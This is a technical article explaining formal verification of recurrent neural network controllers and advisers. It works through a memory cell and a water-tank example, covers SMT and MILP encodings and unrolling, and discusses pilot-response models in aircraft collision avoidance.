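# Formal verification of recurrent neural networks in safety-critical control

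## Recurrent networks in control, and what a verifier does

The output of a recurrent neural network depends on both the current input and a memory of earlier inputs. A feed-forward network has no such memory, so the same input always gives the same output. A recurrent network may act as a controller, whose output moves a machine directly, or as an adviser, whose output goes to a person who can follow it, delay or refuse. Formal verification uses a solver to check whether any admissible sequence of inputs can make the network, alone or together with the machine it steers, break a stated requirement. Most verification methods were first developed for feed-forward networks. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, found very little work on recurrent ones, and Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism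 Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, describe the same imbalance.

### Why a controller needs memory

Sensors rarely report everything that matters for the next action. For example, a sensor may give a pendulum's angle but not its speed. A reading of ten degrees from upright is the same whether the pendulum is rising or falling, but the right torque differs. Two consecutive readings are enough to tell which way it is moving. Control theorists call such a problem partially observable, and in principle the best action may depend on the whole history of observations and actions. A recurrent network replaces that history with its hidden state, a vector of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next.

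Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, measured how much this matters in simulation. In one task, a cart had to swing a hinged pole upright. The agent received the cart's position and the pole's angle but no velocities, and the pole's length changed between episodes without any signal. An agent with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network described below, solved the task every time, while a feed-forward agent failed entirely. With the velocities added, the feed-forward agent partly solved the task, but less reliably than the recurrent agent, because it still could not infer the pole's length. In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target whose position appeared only in the first of 80 observations. The recurrent agents succeeded again, and the feed-forward ones failed on the part that needed memory.

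Recurrent controllers now fly real aircraft. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one network with 16 hidden units and 2,084 parameters and flew it on ten quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. The network receives no reading of motor speed, mass or wind, so it has to infer what it needs to know about them from how the aircraft responded to earlier commands. The controller in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) uses camera images and its previous command, with no estimate of position, velocity or attitude. Memory helps only if the history contains the missing information, an assumption that *Learning Memory-Dependent Continuous Control from Demonstrations* (2021) makes explicit.

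### The plain network, the LSTM and the GRU

The plain recurrent network, also known as an Elman network, updates its hidden state with one formula:

$$h_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step. Training sets the weights, which are the entries of the matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ and the vector $b$. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. Common choices are ReLU, which is $\max(0, z)$, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which lies between 0 and 1, and tanh, which lies between −1 and 1. A further layer turns $h_t$ into the output. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) counts the initial hidden state $h_0$ as part of the network. A verifier has to do the same, because the same inputs can produce a different run if $h_0$ is different.

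Plain networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training sends an error signal backwards through the time steps, and over many steps the signal tends to fade away or to blow up. Heess and colleagues suspected this when their plain recurrent agent did considerably worse than the LSTM on episodes of 350 steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) reduce the problem with gates, learned factors between 0 and 1 that decide what the memory keeps. In the equations below $\sigma$ always means the sigmoid, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $[h_{t-1}, x_t]$ is the old hidden state and the new input joined into one vector. The LSTM computes

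$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state $c_{t-1}$ the LSTM keeps. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result it passes to the rest of the network. The LSTM carries both $c_t$ and $h_t$ forward, so its full memory is the pair.

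The GRU manages with two gates and a single memory vector. In the convention of Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, with the symbols matched to those above, it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_z) \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r [h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_r) \\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W_h [r_t \odot h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_h) \\
h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t
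\end{aligned}$$

The update gate $z_t$ mixes old memory with new, keeping the old value when $z_t$ is near 1 and overwriting it when $z_t$ is near 0. (Some texts swap the roles of $z_t$ and $1-z_t$.) The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old memory goes into the new candidate. Gates help training but make verification harder. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, whereas a gate multiplies one curved function by another quantity that also varies. Lin and colleagues identify these products as a main difficulty for LSTMs.

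### A network small enough to check by hand

Jacoby and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with a single memory cell:

$$v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad v_0 = 0, \qquad -3 \le x_t \le 3$$

The output at each step is $v_t$. The cell behaves like the water level in a tank, which rises with inflow, falls with outflow and cannot drop below zero. Four steps with the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 go as follows.

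| Step | Memory before | Input | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

At step 3 the input −1 gives the output 1. At step 1 the same input would have given 0.

Suppose now that the output must stay below 16 during the first five steps. To check this requirement, an engineer writes a formula that describes a violation of it. The unknowns are the five inputs and the five outputs. The formula states that every input lies between −3 and 3, that every output follows from the update rule, and that at least one output is 16 or more. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its unknowns makes it true. For example, "$x > 2$ and $x < 5$" is satisfiable because $x = 3$ works, but "$x > 5$ and $x < 2$" is not.

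If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the requirement. If it shows that the formula is unsatisfiable, no such run exists, which proves the requirement. Here the formula is unsatisfiable because each step adds at most 3, so five steps reach at most 15. If 16 is replaced with 15, the formula becomes satisfiable, and the only counterexample is five inputs of 3.

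The yearly competition for verification tools, whose benchmarks include feed-forward image classifiers, uses the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that each specification describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. A tool can also run out of time or stop without an answer, which leaves the question open.

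A result's horizon is the number of time steps it covers. The horizon in the example is five, so the proof does not cover a sixth step, when an input of 3 can bring the output to 18. The example also allows the inputs to take any values within their limits. In a closed loop, the controller's output changes the machine and therefore the controller's next input, so the formula must also include a plant model, which is a mathematical description of the machine.

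### SAT, SMT and MILP

Solvers differ in the kind of formula they accept. SAT solvers accept formulas that join true-or-false unknowns with "and", "or" and "not". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes work that translates feed-forward networks into SAT when their weights and activations take only two values. The memory cell has real-valued inputs, so SAT formulas cannot represent it.

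Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT with theories such as real arithmetic. If $s = v_{t-1} + x_t$, one step of the cell requires that either $s \ge 0$ and $v_t = s$, or $s < 0$ and $v_t = 0$. According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a Boolean search proposes which of the constraints hold, and a theory solver checks whether any numbers can satisfy them together. If no numbers can, the theory solver returns an explanation of the conflict, and the search excludes every combination that repeats it. Two SMT solvers made for neural networks, Reluplex and Planet, appeared in 2017.

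MILP, mixed-integer linear programming, allows only linear equations and inequalities but lets some variables take whole numbers alone. A variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1 then plays the part of the "either, or". With a constant $M$ larger than any sum that can occur (100 is ample here), four inequalities describe the cell exactly:

$$v_t \ge s, \qquad v_t \ge 0, \qquad v_t \le s + M(1-\delta), \qquad v_t \le M\delta$$

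Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $v_t = s$, and $\delta = 0$ forces $v_t = 0$. No finite set of linear pieces reproduces a sigmoid or a tanh exactly. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on neural controllers in closed loop, lists this and poor scaling to large networks as the two limits of MILP.

Methods other than MILP also have this scaling problem. Five steps of the memory cell involve five either-or choices, so there are at most 32 combinations. A plain ReLU network with 16 hidden units involves 1,600 such choices over 100 steps. Solvers skip most combinations, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple feed-forward ReLU networks, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

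### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false requirement, and complete if it always gives an answer. An exact SMT or MILP search on the five-step memory cell is both, if it is allowed to finish. A program that tries a thousand random runs and declares the requirement proven if none reaches the limit always gives an answer but is unsound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a sound method's counterexamples must also be genuine. Jacoby and colleagues claim soundness only for proofs, so a violation their method reports may be one that no run of the network can produce.

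A wrong answer is much worse than none, and the competition's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct result scores 10 points, "unknown" scores 0 and an incorrect result scores minus 150.

Methods give up completeness mainly to gain speed. They over-approximate the network by replacing it with a simpler description that includes every true behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. Suppose the memory cell can gain at most 3 per step, but the description allows 3.1. Five steps then reach at most 15.5, which is below 16, and because the description includes every real run, the real cell must also stay below 16. If the description allows 3.5 per step, the bound becomes 17.5. The method then reports a possible violation, although the true maximum is 15, and cannot determine whether the real cell stays below 16.

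The tolerable slack per step also shrinks as the horizon grows. It must stay below 0.2 over five steps, but below 0.01 over 100 steps with a limit of 301 and a true maximum of 300.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, describe this build-up in practice. They study robustness properties, which require that small changes to an input sequence leave the decision unchanged, and report that fast approximate methods often fail to certify inputs that are robust. They split the problem into cases at the time steps that matter most, which makes the results more precise but takes longer to compute. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, present a method for ReLU networks in closed loop that treats a chosen number of units exactly and approximates the rest, so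 a user can choose how much exactness to give up for speed. The winning tool of the 2026 competition combines fast approximate bounds with case splitting and, for smaller networks, mixed-integer programming, although Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, presents complete and approximate verification as separate families.

Without a bound on the number of time steps, complete verification is impossible in general. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every plain recurrent network with ReLU memory and a sigmoid output, whether some input string, however long, drives the output to at least one half. With sigmoid or tanh activations, it is unknown whether his full specification language is decidable even for feed-forward networks, because that question is equivalent to Tarski's unsolved problem about the exponential function.

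### Testing, training data and generalisation

Testing runs the network on a sample of input sequences, whereas verification covers every sequence within the stated bounds. For example, the claim that the memory cell stays below 14 for five steps is false, but only sequences whose inputs add up to at least 14 refute it. If a tester draws each input uniformly at random between −3 and 3, the chance of hitting such a sequence is 1 in 933,120, and a million runs would find none about a third of the time. Trying the largest inputs would expose the error immediately, but in a trained network it is rarely obvious which inputs produce the extreme values.

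Statistics can make testing more precise, but the result is still not a proof. Bonassi and colleagues describe a procedure for recurrent networks that serve as plant models. The procedure samples runs, fits a range around the outputs and bounds the probability that a new random run leaves that range. By their formula, about 3,000 runs are enough to bound this probability at one per cent with 99.9999 per cent confidence. The bound applies to the distribution the tester sampled from, and violations as rare as those of the memory cell could still occur.

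Building any network also involves a different kind of testing. An algorithm adjusts the weights using a training set, and the developers hold back a test set until the end to measure performance. A network generalises if it also behaves sensibly on data outside the training set. Eschmann and colleagues trained their controller on 1,000 simulated quadrotors and measured its performance in simulation on seven others. Bonassi and colleagues describe a common method for time series, in which developers cut a recorded experiment into partly overlapping pieces and distribute them at random over the training set, the test set and a validation set, which they use to decide when to stop training. A test piece can then share measurements with a training piece, and when it does, a good test score is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears.

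A verifier works from the weights, the update rule and the stated bounds, and needs none of this data. Its proof therefore also holds for input sequences unlike any in the training set. However, the proof covers only the requirement being checked. For example, a memory cell stuck at zero would be useless, but it would still stay below 16 on every sequence.

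## Stating the requirement for a controller and for an adviser

A verifier checks a formula, so an engineer first has to turn a requirement such as "the tank must not overflow" into constraints on numbers. For a controller, the constraints describe the network and the plant. For an adviser, they also have to describe what a person does with the advice.

Suppose the level of a water tank must stay at or below 100. At each time step, a recurrent network decides whether to open a valve. During the step, inflow adds from 0 to 10 units, and the valve drains 15 if it is open.

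### The closed loop

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, defined such a loop formally and knew of no earlier method for verifying systems that contain a recurrent network. Their environment is the plant together with its sensors. It has a set of states $S$, a set of observations $O$, an observation function $o$ that gives the sensor reading in each state, and a transition function $t_E$ that gives the next state from the current state and the network's action. A set $I$ contains the permitted initial states. The agent is a function $f$ from finite sequences of observations to actions, and a recurrent network with ReLU activations computes it. A run then follows

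$$a_n = f\big(o(s_0), o(s_1), \dots, o(s_n)\big), \qquad s_{n+1} = t_E(s_n, a_n), \qquad s_0 \in I$$

A feed-forward network would compute $a_n$ from $o(s_n)$ alone. In the tank, the state is the level, $a_n$ is 1 if the valve is open and 0 if it is shut, and with an inflow of $w_n$ the next level is

$$s_{n+1} = \max(0,\; s_n + w_n - 15a_n), \qquad 0 \le w_n \le 10$$

This does not quite fit the definition, because $t_E$ returns a single next state and nobody knows the inflow in advance. For a fixed horizon, the engineer can solve this by adding the future inflows to the initial state, as a list of numbers between 0 and 10, and choosing an observation function that hides them from the network. A proof that covers every initial state then also covers every sequence of inflows.

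Akintunde and colleagues also assume that linear constraints describe the initial states, the observation function and the transition function, at least to a good approximation. A proof about an approximated plant holds for the real plant only if the approximation error is too small to matter or the formula allows for it.

### Requirements about time

The requirements in this framework are written in a simplified version of linear temporal logic, a standard notation for describing how a system behaves over time. They take two forms, both of which refer to constraints on the state of the environment. A requirement on the tank therefore concerns the true level, even if the sensor reading differs.

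The formula $X^k C$ means that the constraint $C$ holds after $k$ steps. Akintunde and colleagues give the example of a cart on a track of length 100, where $X^5(x \le 10)$ requires the cart to be within 10 of the start after five steps. The formula does not constrain the steps in between, so a tank whose level $s$ reaches 110 after three steps and is back at 95 after five satisfies $X^5(s \le 100)$. To cover all five steps, an engineer has to check $X^1$ to $X^5$ one by one, because the language does not allow two formulas to be joined with "and".

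The other form, $C_1\,U^{\le k}\,C_2$, means that $C_2$ holds within $k$ steps and $C_1$ holds until then. Suppose the tank's controller opens the valve whenever the level exceeds 90. The formula $(s \le 100)\,U^{\le 2}\,(s \le 90)$ requires a full tank to drop to 90 within two steps without overflowing. It holds for every initial level up to 100, since the worst case is 100, then 95, then 90, but it fails with $k = 1$ because a full tank is still at 95 after one step.

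Akintunde and colleagues used the first form in their experiment. A recurrent network with 16 hidden units pushed a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. The pendulum started upright or slightly to the right, at rest or moving further right. The requirement was $X^n(\theta > -\varepsilon)$ for $n$ up to eight, which means that after $n$ steps the pendulum leans less than $\varepsilon$ to the left. This is a weak requirement, because a pendulum that has toppled to the right also meets it. The network received both the angle and the angular velocity, so the task did not require memory. A feed-forward network modelled the pendulum's physics.

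### Robustness, single decisions and the whole loop

A robustness property requires only that the network's decision stay the same for input sequences within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one recorded sequence at each step. The property does not involve the plant, so a network that never opens the valve satisfies it even though the tank overflows. A safe controller has to switch from "shut" to "open" at some level, and it fails a robustness check for readings close to that level even though it is behaving correctly.

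A single-step requirement forbids a certain action in a certain situation. For the tank, the network must open the valve whenever the level exceeds 90, because ten more units would otherwise take it over the limit. With a recurrent network, the same reading can lead to different actions, so the requirement has to hold for every feasible hidden state, which means every hidden state that some real history of inputs can produce. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write a violation as

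$$\exists\, h \in \mathcal{H}^* : \; f(h, o) \le 0$$

Here $o$ is the current observation, $\mathcal{H}^*$ is the set of feasible hidden states, and $f$ is now a score that is positive exactly when the network avoids the forbidden action.

Closed-loop safety is a requirement on whole runs. No run that starts in $I$ may reach an unsafe state within the horizon:

$$\forall s_0 \in I, \;\; \forall n \le k : \; s_n \notin S_{\text{unsafe}}$$

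For the tank, the single-step rule is enough to prove that the level never passes 100, however long the run. If the valve is shut, the level is at most 90 and rises to at most 100. If the valve is open, the level is at most 100 and falls by at least 5, unless the tank runs empty. The proof depends on the plant model, and few plants have one this simple.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the same idea to aircraft. It starts from an envelope, a rule that lists the acceptable advisories in each situation and that earlier work had proven safe for the closed loop. The verifier then only has to check that the network's choice always lies inside the envelope. The networks were feed-forward, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and the check found an unsafe one. After advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, it advised a descent at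 that rate.

Without such an envelope, single-step requirements are much weaker. In an earlier study, for example, the solver Reluplex checked that a feed-forward network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties sanity checks because they do not guarantee safety over time.

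Most work on recurrent networks has not got even that far. Marzari and Marchesini observe that existing methods mainly address robustness, over a fixed horizon and with bounded changes to the inputs. In the table of methods in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the two entries that accept recurrent networks both check single steps, and none of the three multi-step entries accepts them. The gap is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the table omits the method of Akintunde and colleagues, which checks a closed loop although Marzari and Marchesini list it under robustness.

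Robustness is not enough for control, mainly because the network's own decisions determine what inputs it receives next in operation, while a recorded sequence shows what the sensors reported when some controller was acting. Marzari and colleagues point out that a network can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. The same feedback makes closed-loop proofs computationally demanding. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that any slack in the bounds on the network's output enters the bounds on its next input, so the slack compounds over time.

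### Advice that a person carries out

Suppose the network only advises, and an operator opens the valve by hand up to $d$ steps after the advice. The network must then advise opening the valve whenever the level exceeds $90 - 10d$, which is 70 for $d = 2$. The worst case, with full inflow and the slowest permitted operator, is as follows.

| Step | Level | Advice | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | none | shut |
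| 1 | 80 | open | shut |
| 2 | 90 | open | shut |
| 3 | 100 | open | open |
| 4 | 95 | open | open |

If the adviser had also given no advice at 71, the level would have reached 101 before the valve opened. The delay also restricts the permitted initial states. A controller can keep a tank that starts at 95 within its limit, but no adviser can with a two-step delay, so the initial level may be at most 80. The same network could therefore meet the requirement for a controller but fail the one for an adviser.

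The formula represents the operator as a set of possible responses. At each step, the valve may follow the current advice or the advice from any of the last $d$ steps, and the requirement must hold for every such choice. If the set also includes refusing the advice permanently, no adviser can meet the requirement. The engineer must then either assume that the operator never refuses permanently, or give each response a probability and bound the probability of an overflow.

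### How collision-avoidance studies model pilots

Aircraft collision avoidance is the most developed example of both approaches, although its networks are feed-forward. The ACAS X family of systems looks up its advice in a large numeric table. Julian and Kochenderfer built a simplified open version called VerticalCAS, which gives one of nine advisories each second, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "clear of conflict". They replaced its table with nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 ReLU units. The networks cut the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and matched the table's advisory 94.9 per cent of the time.

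The previous advisory determines which of the nine networks is in use. The system therefore stores its last output, but outside the networks, and a verifier can treat it as one more state variable. This variable takes only nine values, whereas a recurrent network's hidden state is a vector of real numbers whose meaning nobody has specified.

Julian and Kochenderfer model the pilot's response to each advisory as a range of possible accelerations. After the climb advisory, the aircraft accelerates upwards at between 8.33 and 16.2 feet per second squared until it reaches the required climb rate, which it then holds. After "clear of conflict", it can accelerate at up to 10.7 feet per second squared in either direction. The requirement is that no run reaches a near mid-air collision, defined as less than 100 feet of vertical separation and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. They proved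 this for bounded accelerations, and found that wider bounds can make unsafe encounters possible.

A slow pilot can have the same effect. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) models a pilot who may follow any advisory from the last few seconds, just as the tank's operator may. The guarantee no longer holds when the delay can be up to three seconds. Suppose an aircraft is slightly below another and the system advises a descent, but the pilot keeps climbing for a few seconds. Once the aircraft is above the other, the system reverses its advice to "climb", just as the pilot starts to carry out the old advice to descend. This sequence is plausible in a cockpit, but the lost guarantee does not by itself prove that a collision can happen, because the method over-approximates.

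Modelling the pilot as a set of possible responses treats extremely unlikely responses the same as ordinary ones. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced the set with a probability distribution in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. In their model, the aircraft responds to the previous second's advisory, which builds in a short delay. After a climb advisory, it accelerates upwards at a third of $g$ with probability 0.5, upwards at half of $g$ with probability 0.3, and downwards at a third of $g$ with probability 0.2. The other aircraft accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability.

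To bound the probability of a near collision, they divided the networks' input space into small cells and used a verification tool to find the set $A_c$ of advisories that the network could give somewhere in cell $c$. The bound $P(c)$ is 1 for cells that overlap the collision region, and elsewhere it follows

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C'_i} P(c')$$

Here $i$ runs over the combinations of the two aircraft's accelerations, $p_i$ is the probability of each combination, and $C'_i$ contains the cells that the encounter could enter next. Both maxima take the worst case, so the result can be too high but never too low. The size of the overestimate depends on the cells. In a simplified test where the other aircraft descended at 90 feet per second, the bound was 1, which is useless, with 340,000 cells and 0.0268 with 12 million.

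For the full model, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, Katz and colleagues guarantee a probability below 0.0473 if both aircraft are in level flight, and below 0.0605 for every starting state in the model. The computation took about ten days. The larger figure, about one in 17, is an upper limit for one encounter from the worst starting cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast. It depends entirely on the model of the pilot.

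Evidence on real pilots comes from TCAS, the rule-based system in current airliners. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined radar recordings from core European airspace and concluded that pilots often do not fly TCAS advisories correctly. *What's Going On Up There?*, an article on the study by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that pilots followed only 38 per cent of advisories. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still did not fly almost a third correctly. According to IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 per cent of cases.

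These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.2 in Katz and colleagues' model, because the radar study classifies whole manoeuvres, while the model draws a new acceleration every second. This difference matters more than the numbers, because the model gives eight continuous seconds of acceleration in the wrong direction a probability of $0.2^8$, or about 1 in 390,000. But a pilot who has misunderstood the advisory may well keep going the wrong way for that long.

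In the tank example, with the threshold at 70 and full inflow, the operator has three chances to open the valve, at 80, 90 and 100. If the operator ignores each piece of advice independently with probability 0.2, the chance of missing all three is 0.008. If instead one operator in five ignores all advice, that chance is 0.2.

Pilot responses also vary between encounters. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that a model that treats all encounters alike can underestimate the risk in those where pilots are unlikely to respond. The choice of model affects both the design and the verification of an adviser. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, note that advice optimised for a pilot who always responds the same way can become less safe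 when real pilots deviate, so they optimise for a distribution of responses. Even so, Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, finds that operational validation has mainly relied on deterministic simulations.

### A noisy sensor

So far the tank's network has received the exact level, and a controller without memory would have been enough. Now suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 5 in either direction. A reading of 88 then means a level between 83 and 93, so a controller without memory has to open the valve because the level may exceed 90. It stays safe if it opens at every reading above 85, but it then sometimes drains the tank from a level just over 80.

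The previous reading can settle the matter. If it was 72 and the valve was shut, the level was at most 77 and is now at most 87, so the valve can stay shut. If it was 84, the level may now be as high as 93, and the valve has to open. A recurrent controller can handle both cases by remembering one number, the highest level that the readings so far allow. If $y_n$ is the current reading, this number is

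$$u_n = \min\big(y_n + 5,\; \max(0,\; u_{n-1} + 10 - 15a_{n-1})\big), \qquad u_0 = y_0 + 5$$

The controller opens the valve whenever $u_n$ exceeds 90.

No single-step requirement on the reading alone fits this controller. It is safe but would fail "open above 85". A network could satisfy "open above 95", where the level certainly exceeds 90, and still leave the valve shut at a level of 93 and a reading of 88, and the tank could overflow at the next step. The requirement has to cover histories, which means that the level must stay at or below 100 at every step of the horizon for every initial level up to 100, every sequence of inflows and every sequence of sensor errors of at most 5. In Akintunde and colleagues' framework, the sensor errors can be included with the inflows in the part of the state that the network does not observe.

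The histories must also be possible. A verifier that combines any hidden state with any level could pair a remembered maximum of 40 with a level of 95 one step later. The controller would then leave the valve shut and the tank would overflow, but this combination cannot occur in a real run because the level rises by at most 10 per step.

Too narrow a set of histories is just as misleading. Suppose the sensor fails once and reports 40 when the level is 80. The remembered maximum drops to 45 and can then rise by only 10 per step. With full inflow, the level rises to 90, 100 and 110 while the remembered maximum rises only to 55, 65 and 75, even though every later reading is correct. A controller without memory would have opened the valve at the next reading, 90. The proof assumes errors of at most 5, so it remains valid but does not cover this run. If such a fault can occur, the requirement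 must include it, and the horizon must extend at least three steps past the fault to capture the overflow.

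## Checking a fixed number of steps by unrolling

If a requirement covers a fixed number of time steps, a verifier can replace the recurrent network with a feed-forward one, which has no memory. It copies the recurrent network once per time step and feeds the hidden state from each copy into the next. The combined network takes the whole input sequence at once and gives the same output as the original. This method, called unrolling, lets tools built for feed-forward networks check recurrent ones. When Jacoby and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020, unrolling was the only general approach available.

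The main drawback of unrolling is the size of the network it produces. By their count, unrolling a network with $n$ memory units to check a requirement over $t$ steps produces a feed-forward network with $(t-1)n$ additional nodes. The computation needed to check a feed-forward network can grow exponentially with its size, so they considered unrolling practical only for small networks and a few steps.

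### Five copies of the memory cell

Unrolling the memory cell for five steps gives these constraints, for $t = 1, \dots, 5$:

$$v_0 = 0, \qquad -3 \le x_t \le 3, \qquad s_t = v_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad v_t = \max(0, s_t)$$

The violation is one more constraint, which joins five inequalities with "or":

$$v_1 \ge 16 \;\;\text{or}\;\; v_2 \ge 16 \;\;\text{or}\;\; v_3 \ge 16 \;\;\text{or}\;\; v_4 \ge 16 \;\;\text{or}\;\; v_5 \ge 16$$

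Each step adds at most 3, so no output exceeds 15 and none of the five inequalities can hold.

A sixth copy adds the unknowns $x_6$, $s_6$ and $v_6$ and the option $v_6 \ge 16$. Six inputs of 3 satisfy this option because they bring $v_6$ to 18. An engineer who needs a longer horizon therefore has to build and solve a larger formula.

### The exact encoding of a ReLU

A MILP solver needs the constraint $v = \max(0, s)$ in linear form. The encoding given earlier used one large constant $M$. A better version uses a lower bound $l < 0$ and an upper bound $u > 0$ on the sum $s$, together with a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

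$$v \ge s, \qquad v \ge 0, \qquad v \le s - l(1-\delta), \qquad v \le u\delta$$

As before, $\delta = 1$ forces $v = s$ and $\delta = 0$ forces $v = 0$. If the bounds show that $s$ is never negative, the solver can set $v = s$ and drop $\delta$. If $s$ is never positive, it can set $v = 0$.

The bounds affect the cost because a MILP solver usually begins by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. The largest output this relaxed problem allows for a given $s$ is

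$$v = \frac{u(s-l)}{u-l}$$

At step $t$ of the memory cell, $s$ lies between $-3$ and $3t$. With these bounds, the relaxed problem also has a maximum of 15 after five steps, so the solver proves the requirement without fixing any values of $\delta$. With $M = 100$ in place of both bounds, the relaxed problem allows an output of 51.5 after one step and 99.8 after five. The solver then has to fix values of $\delta$, even though both encodings describe the same cell.

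### Case splitting in Reluplex and Marabou

The SMT solver Reluplex and its successor Marabou split a ReLU with input $s$ and output $v$ into two cases. The ReLU is active if $s \ge 0$ and $v = s$, and inactive if $s \le 0$ and $v = 0$. Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, and these are easy to solve.

Reluplex delays splitting the problem into cases. It first uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to find numbers that satisfy everything except the ReLUs. If some ReLU then has an input of 2 and an output of 5, for example, Reluplex changes one of the two numbers so that they match. This may break a linear constraint, which the simplex method then restores. Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when the same ReLU keeps needing repair. Marabou works in much the same way, but does more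 to tighten the bounds and can solve parts of a problem in parallel.

Suppose a solver asks whether $v_5 \ge 16$ is possible for the memory cell, and splits on the last step first.

| Step | Inactive case | Active case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $v_5 = 0$, contradiction | requires $v_4 \ge 13$ |
| 4 | $v_4 = 0$, contradiction | requires $v_3 \ge 10$ |
| 3 | $v_3 = 0$, contradiction | requires $v_2 \ge 7$ |
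| 2 | $v_2 = 0$, contradiction | requires $v_1 \ge 4$ |
| 1 | $v_1 = 0$, contradiction | requires $x_1 \ge 4$, contradiction |

The search ends after six cases, although five ReLUs have 32 combinations. A solver that started by splitting on the first step, without using bounds, could need many more cases. A trained network has no such obvious splitting order, since each unit depends on many others.

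### Why the worst case is exponential

These searches determine whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. As noted earlier, this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because, given the right case for every ReLU, linear programming can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

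It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A short argument uses logical formulas made of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", all of which must be true. Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies such a formula is a classic NP-complete problem. To turn it into a network, let each unknown be an input between 0 and 1, and compute the clause above as

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (a + (1-b) + c)\big)$$

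For inputs of 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A second expression rules out values in between:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

It rises from 0 to a half and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so requiring it to be 0 forces $x$ to be 0 or 1. The network then has an input that makes every clause 1 exactly when the logical formula is satisfiable. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The argument needs only one hidden layer, and the 2017 Reluplex paper gives a similar proof.

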